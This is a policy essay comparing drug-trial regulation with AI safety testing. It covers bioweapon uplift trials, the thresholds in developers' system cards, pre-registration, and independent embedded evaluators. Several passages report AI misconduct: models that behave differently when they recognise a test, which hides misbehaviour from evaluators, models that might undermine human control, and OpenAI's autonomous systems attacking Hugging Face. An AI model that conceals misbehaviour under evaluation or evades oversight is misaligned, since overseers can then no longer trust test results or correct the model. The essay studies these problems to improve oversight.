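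The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, and with what a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it reached the trial's main endpoint. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have prevented most successes or more than doubled them. The trial would have had about 90% power if the planning assumption had been right, and about 76% if the forecasters had been right. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, even with about three times as many people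 per arm as OpenAI's study.

The other outcomes suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis only after the main one proved too weak, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

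The participants may also have used the models at the equivalent of a low dose. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. But the researchers made the tasks easier than a real attempt would be. They supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate steps.

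In drug trials, a poor surrogate usually helps the sponsor because it makes the benefit look bigger. In an AI test, a surrogate that exaggerates uplift usually hurts the developer because it makes the model look more dangerous. The gap between these two studies suggests that tests on a computer may exaggerate uplift, although the participants and tasks differed. A developer that relies on such tests may therefore be trying to save money rather than to make its model look safer. A computer can score a model in hours, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks.

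One funder of the laboratory trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. The team registered its main endpoint in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour one group.

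### What the newest system cards compare

Anthropic used uplift trials to test Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its later trials show how the result depends on the comparator. Participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card. The averages were 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview therefore cut errors by 35% compared with Opus 4.6, but by 23% compared with Opus 4.5. Participants did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, so chance or differences between participants may have influenced the results.

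Comparing a new model with an earlier one shows how much has changed between them, but not how much either adds to what a person could find with an internet search. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, no single comparison will look alarming, even if the total change is large.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2.

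The tests behind that judgment were demanding in some ways. Most of the human testers used a version of the model that had web search and research tools and lacked the usual safeguards. But the groups were small, and only three chemistry experts rated the model. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time.

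In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

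Every team had the model, so the exercise resembled a single-arm drug trial and could not measure how much the model contributed. Comparing generalists who had the model with specialists who did not would have better tested whether the model can replace a specialist, and the generalists might have done even better in that comparison. Anthropic nevertheless acknowledged that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 mainly because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

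The score that counts as worrying can matter as much as the number of participants. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model had to succeed on all ten targets to reach even the "low concern" level. A model with a 90% chance of success on each target would reach that level only about 35% of the time. The standard made no difference for Mythos 5.1, which succeeded on one target. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect real-world success. The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions, above the threshold of 0.22, which was the average score of human experts. Anthropic counted that result as evidence that the model may have CB-1 capabilities.

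It is hard to tell what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. According to the model's November system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but asked what number would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would catch a truly dangerous model in advance.

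A drug company running a noninferiority trial has to state its margin before it sees the results, and regulators can reject a margin that is too wide. An AI developer can revise its threshold between models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such a change can be an improvement, because developers are still learning which abilities matter, but it makes results from different models harder to compare.

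OpenAI has also added harder tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, made up of question sets and computational tasks. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate tests for "High" biological capability and for "Critical", the level above. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the newer tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments run by seven academics, so it cannot have memorised the answers. In another, it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

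A harder test can still give an imprecise result. If a model judged 14 of the 21 experiments correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 43% to 85%. OpenAI describes this test as exploratory, which is appropriate for a sample of that size.

### Acting on inconclusive results

Developers have several times chosen caution when a test result was unclear, whereas a developer that wanted only to avoid safeguards would have treated the result as a pass. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for stricter protections, so it released the model with those protections, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

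The same thing happened with the CB-2 threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision that the model fell below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then restricted access to the model's more dangerous biological abilities and did the same for Mythos 5.1.

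While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. One way a model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By the time of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

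Sometimes the tests are too easy to show how much a model can do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It relied partly on other evidence to conclude that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A low score on a harder test would be reassuring if the elicitation was good.

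Developers may act early because they do not want to hurt anyone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both describe such decisions as precautionary or conservative. But caution can also be in their interest. Adding safeguards may be cheaper and much faster than running a study with nearly 400 participants. It may also protect the company from lawsuits and public anger if someone misuses the model. Customers can also take a "Critical" rating as a sign that the model is very capable. These motives are inferences, and readers cannot tell from the system cards how much each one mattered.

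Finding a danger also harms an AI developer less than it can harm a drug company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly despite its Critical rating, after strengthening the safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to organisations it has approved. These measures are closer to putting a warning on a drug's label, or limiting who can prescribe it, than to taking the drug off the market. Developers therefore have less reason to hide a dangerous capability than they would if finding one always stopped the release.

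However, caution can reduce how much anyone learns. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but nobody will have measured well how much the model could help someone who gets round them.

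## Which remedies from drug regulation could work for AI testing?

AI developers choose what to compare a model with, which outcome to measure and what score counts as worrying, and they rarely need anyone's agreement before they run a test. Medicine has four remedies for a similar problem, and AI testing already has a weak version of each. An outside body can set minimum standards for trial design, sponsors can register trials in advance, reports can disclose who designed the trial, and independent researchers can run trials themselves.

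### A minimum design

FDA's limits on extra risk determined how many events companies had to record in the heart safety trials of diabetes drugs, even though FDA did not design the trials. A similar rule for uplift studies could require developers to test a model without its safeguards, compare its users with people who have the internet but no AI tools, and rule out an increase in success above a set margin.

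The cost of a trial would depend largely on the margin. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, halving the margin from 10 percentage points to 5 would raise the number of people needed per group from about 190 to about 760. Using the same comparator for every new model would be much cheaper, and it would stop small improvements over earlier models from adding up to a large one unnoticed.

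The European Union has set some minimum requirements for test design. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Developers can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories promise to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic attacker could, and usually to have qualified independent evaluators test the model too. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories still choose the comparator and endpoint, and they write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

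### Registering a test before it is run

Registration worked in medicine partly because leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials. The sponsorship effect shrank afterwards, though other reforms came in at about the same time. Registration is still incomplete. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a 2019 survey in which only 53 of 82 surgical journals required registration in advance. Under the guideline, researchers should also report where readers can find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. They may change either document for good reasons, but should record what they changed, when and why.

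Before running a test, an AI developer could register the model version, safeguards, elicitation method, comparator, endpoint and the score that would count as worrying. The main endpoint of the laboratory trial of novices was registered this way. But developers publish their own system cards, so no journal can reject an unregistered test.

AI developers can also test in secret much more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and an ethics committee, all of whom know about it, whereas a developer can run an automated test on its own computers in hours. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of scoring below the worrying level on each run. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would make the model look safe about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Registration would therefore have to cover every run, and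 someone would have to check the computer records.

Publishing a full plan could be dangerous if it described how to make a weapon, and any test questions in it could end up in a later model's training data. A developer could instead give the plan to a regulator in confidence, or publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later saw the plan could use the code to check that it had not changed. The register would have to number these codes, because otherwise a developer could file several plans and reveal only the most convenient one.

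### Disclosing who chose the design

SPIRIT, the guideline on trial protocols, calls for a description of the sponsor's role in the trial and any authority it has. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also recommend that protocols state whether the data monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor. CONSORT calls for similar disclosure in the published report. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that the report state whether the funder controlled the final decision on design, conduct, analysis or reporting, and describe any steps taken to limit the funder's influence.

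Readers of older trials often could not tell what role the funder had played. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015, in which 178 reports had a funding statement but half did not describe the funder's role. Of 54 trials that reported only nonprofit funding, 26 also had undisclosed funding from a for-profit organisation. In a separate survey about 200 trials fully funded by industry, researchers said the funder had helped design 173 (87%) and analyse the data in 146 (73%).

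Readers usually know that an AI developer designed its own safety test, so disclosing this would add little. But they rarely know who inside the company made the design choices. Merck's marketing division reportedly designed the ADVANTAGE trial of rofecoxib, and it would be just as useful to know whether an AI company's safety researchers or the managers responsible for a launch decided what score would count as worrying.

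In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that focuses on how developers ran a test. It began with benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. Developers who follow STREAM report which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its abilities, how uncertain the scores are and how humans did on the same questions. They also report what results would have changed their conclusion, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Claude Mythos 5.2. But the standard is voluntary, and its first version was not written mainly for uplift studies.

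A California law passed in 2025 makes some disclosure mandatory. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. Both laws leave the design of the tests to the developer. Readers also have to take the disclosures into account when they judge the results, and the evaluators in the Montreal experiment allowed too little for manipulation, even when they knew it was possible.

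### Tests run by others

Outside researchers have tested AI models for years, but often only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. OpenAI's autonomous systems recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar promise.

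Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic did not use that power or redact anything, but the reviewers saw only its internal risk report.

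OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes other terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
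|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Employee-like" access | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert human control | OpenAI's own alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
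| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff say | Transluce publishes, but only about released models |

All three evaluators can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* calls an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

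OpenAI's terms leave it much of the control over what outsiders study. Transluce will mainly review tests that OpenAI designed, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but the first phase covers a single training run. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could also lead to something like the selective publication of drug trials. If a model behaved so badly that OpenAI never released it, the public might never see Transluce's results.

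Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

METR's first results from Anthropic show what broader access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had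 in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company with a veto might have been tempted to suppress the second conclusion.

However, readers had to take much of the evidence on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason. Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said then that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

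FDA's reviewers also see commercial secrets, but they can refuse to approve a drug, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that it is not too close to the company, but Anthropic could still withdraw its access. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, run by a body that chose the evaluators and set the questions. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund FDA's reviews of their drugs.

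### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The EU can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but the developer does not need EU approval before release, so the burden of proof is like that for a drug already on sale. Even approval before release could come too late if a model did harm while its developer was using it internally. Drug companies need permission before giving a new drug to the first volunteer, so the closest equivalent in AI might be permission to start using a powerful model inside the company.

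AI models also change much faster than drugs. A pill's chemistry stays the same for decades, so a large trial remains useful for years. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November 2026. In the laboratory trial of novices, the sessions alone took eight weeks, so a similar trial could barely finish before the next model arrived. An outside body could approve one design for repeated use, and researchers might reuse the results of the internet-only group. Reusing results would save money, but people recruited at different times may differ, and the internet changes too.

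AI models also differ from pills in that they sometimes behave differently because someone is studying them. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five. Testers would then see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate of 10%. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use can help, and Apollo plans to look for subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models.

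The FDA could tell makers of diabetes drugs to count heart attacks because doctors largely agree on what a heart attack is and why it matters. AI testing has no equally settled endpoint. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no established methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. If a regulator made one of those benchmarks the standard for approval, developers would have even more reason to train for it, and it could become a worse surrogate for safety.

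Finally, patients who take a drug accept its risks in the hope of benefiting from it, and a regulator can weigh the risks and benefits for the same people. If someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, most of the victims will have had no say in whether the model was used. Customers may keep buying the model because they get the benefits and bear little of the risk. Drug regulators can wait for reports of rare side effects after release, but this is a poor plan for AI if the first report could be of thousands of deaths. These differences make drug regulation harder to copy, but they strengthen the case for testing AI models before release.

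### Should a regulator approve AI models?

Gary Marcus, who criticised OpenAI's study of GPT-4, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI systems needed a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. The best argument for such a review is that it would give developers the same reason to run large, careful tests that makers of diabetes drugs had after 2008. A regulator could also reject a lenient margin or a badly chosen comparator before the test began, which disclosure after the test cannot do.

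Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in the same year that licensing AI developers would be neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so more and more people can build one without permission, and licences could entrench the few companies that can afford the process. Delaying a model also does harm if it would have helped doctors or scientists. These objections are weaker for a rule that covers only the few most capable models, whose developers already spend billions of dollars. But such a rule would not cover a cheaper model that reached the same dangerous ability a year or two later.

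Cotra thinks verifying and auditing are valuable roles for outside groups, but worries that people are discussing them before companies make standardised claims that anyone could check. The history of drug regulation gives some support to acting before standards are settled. In 1962 Congress demanded "substantial evidence" that drugs work, eight years before FDA issued detailed rules on what counted as an adequate, well-controlled trial. But by 1962 medical researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade. AI researchers can use randomised trials now to measure biological uplift, though for the risk that a model will evade human control, they do not yet have a method that a regulator could simply write into a rule.
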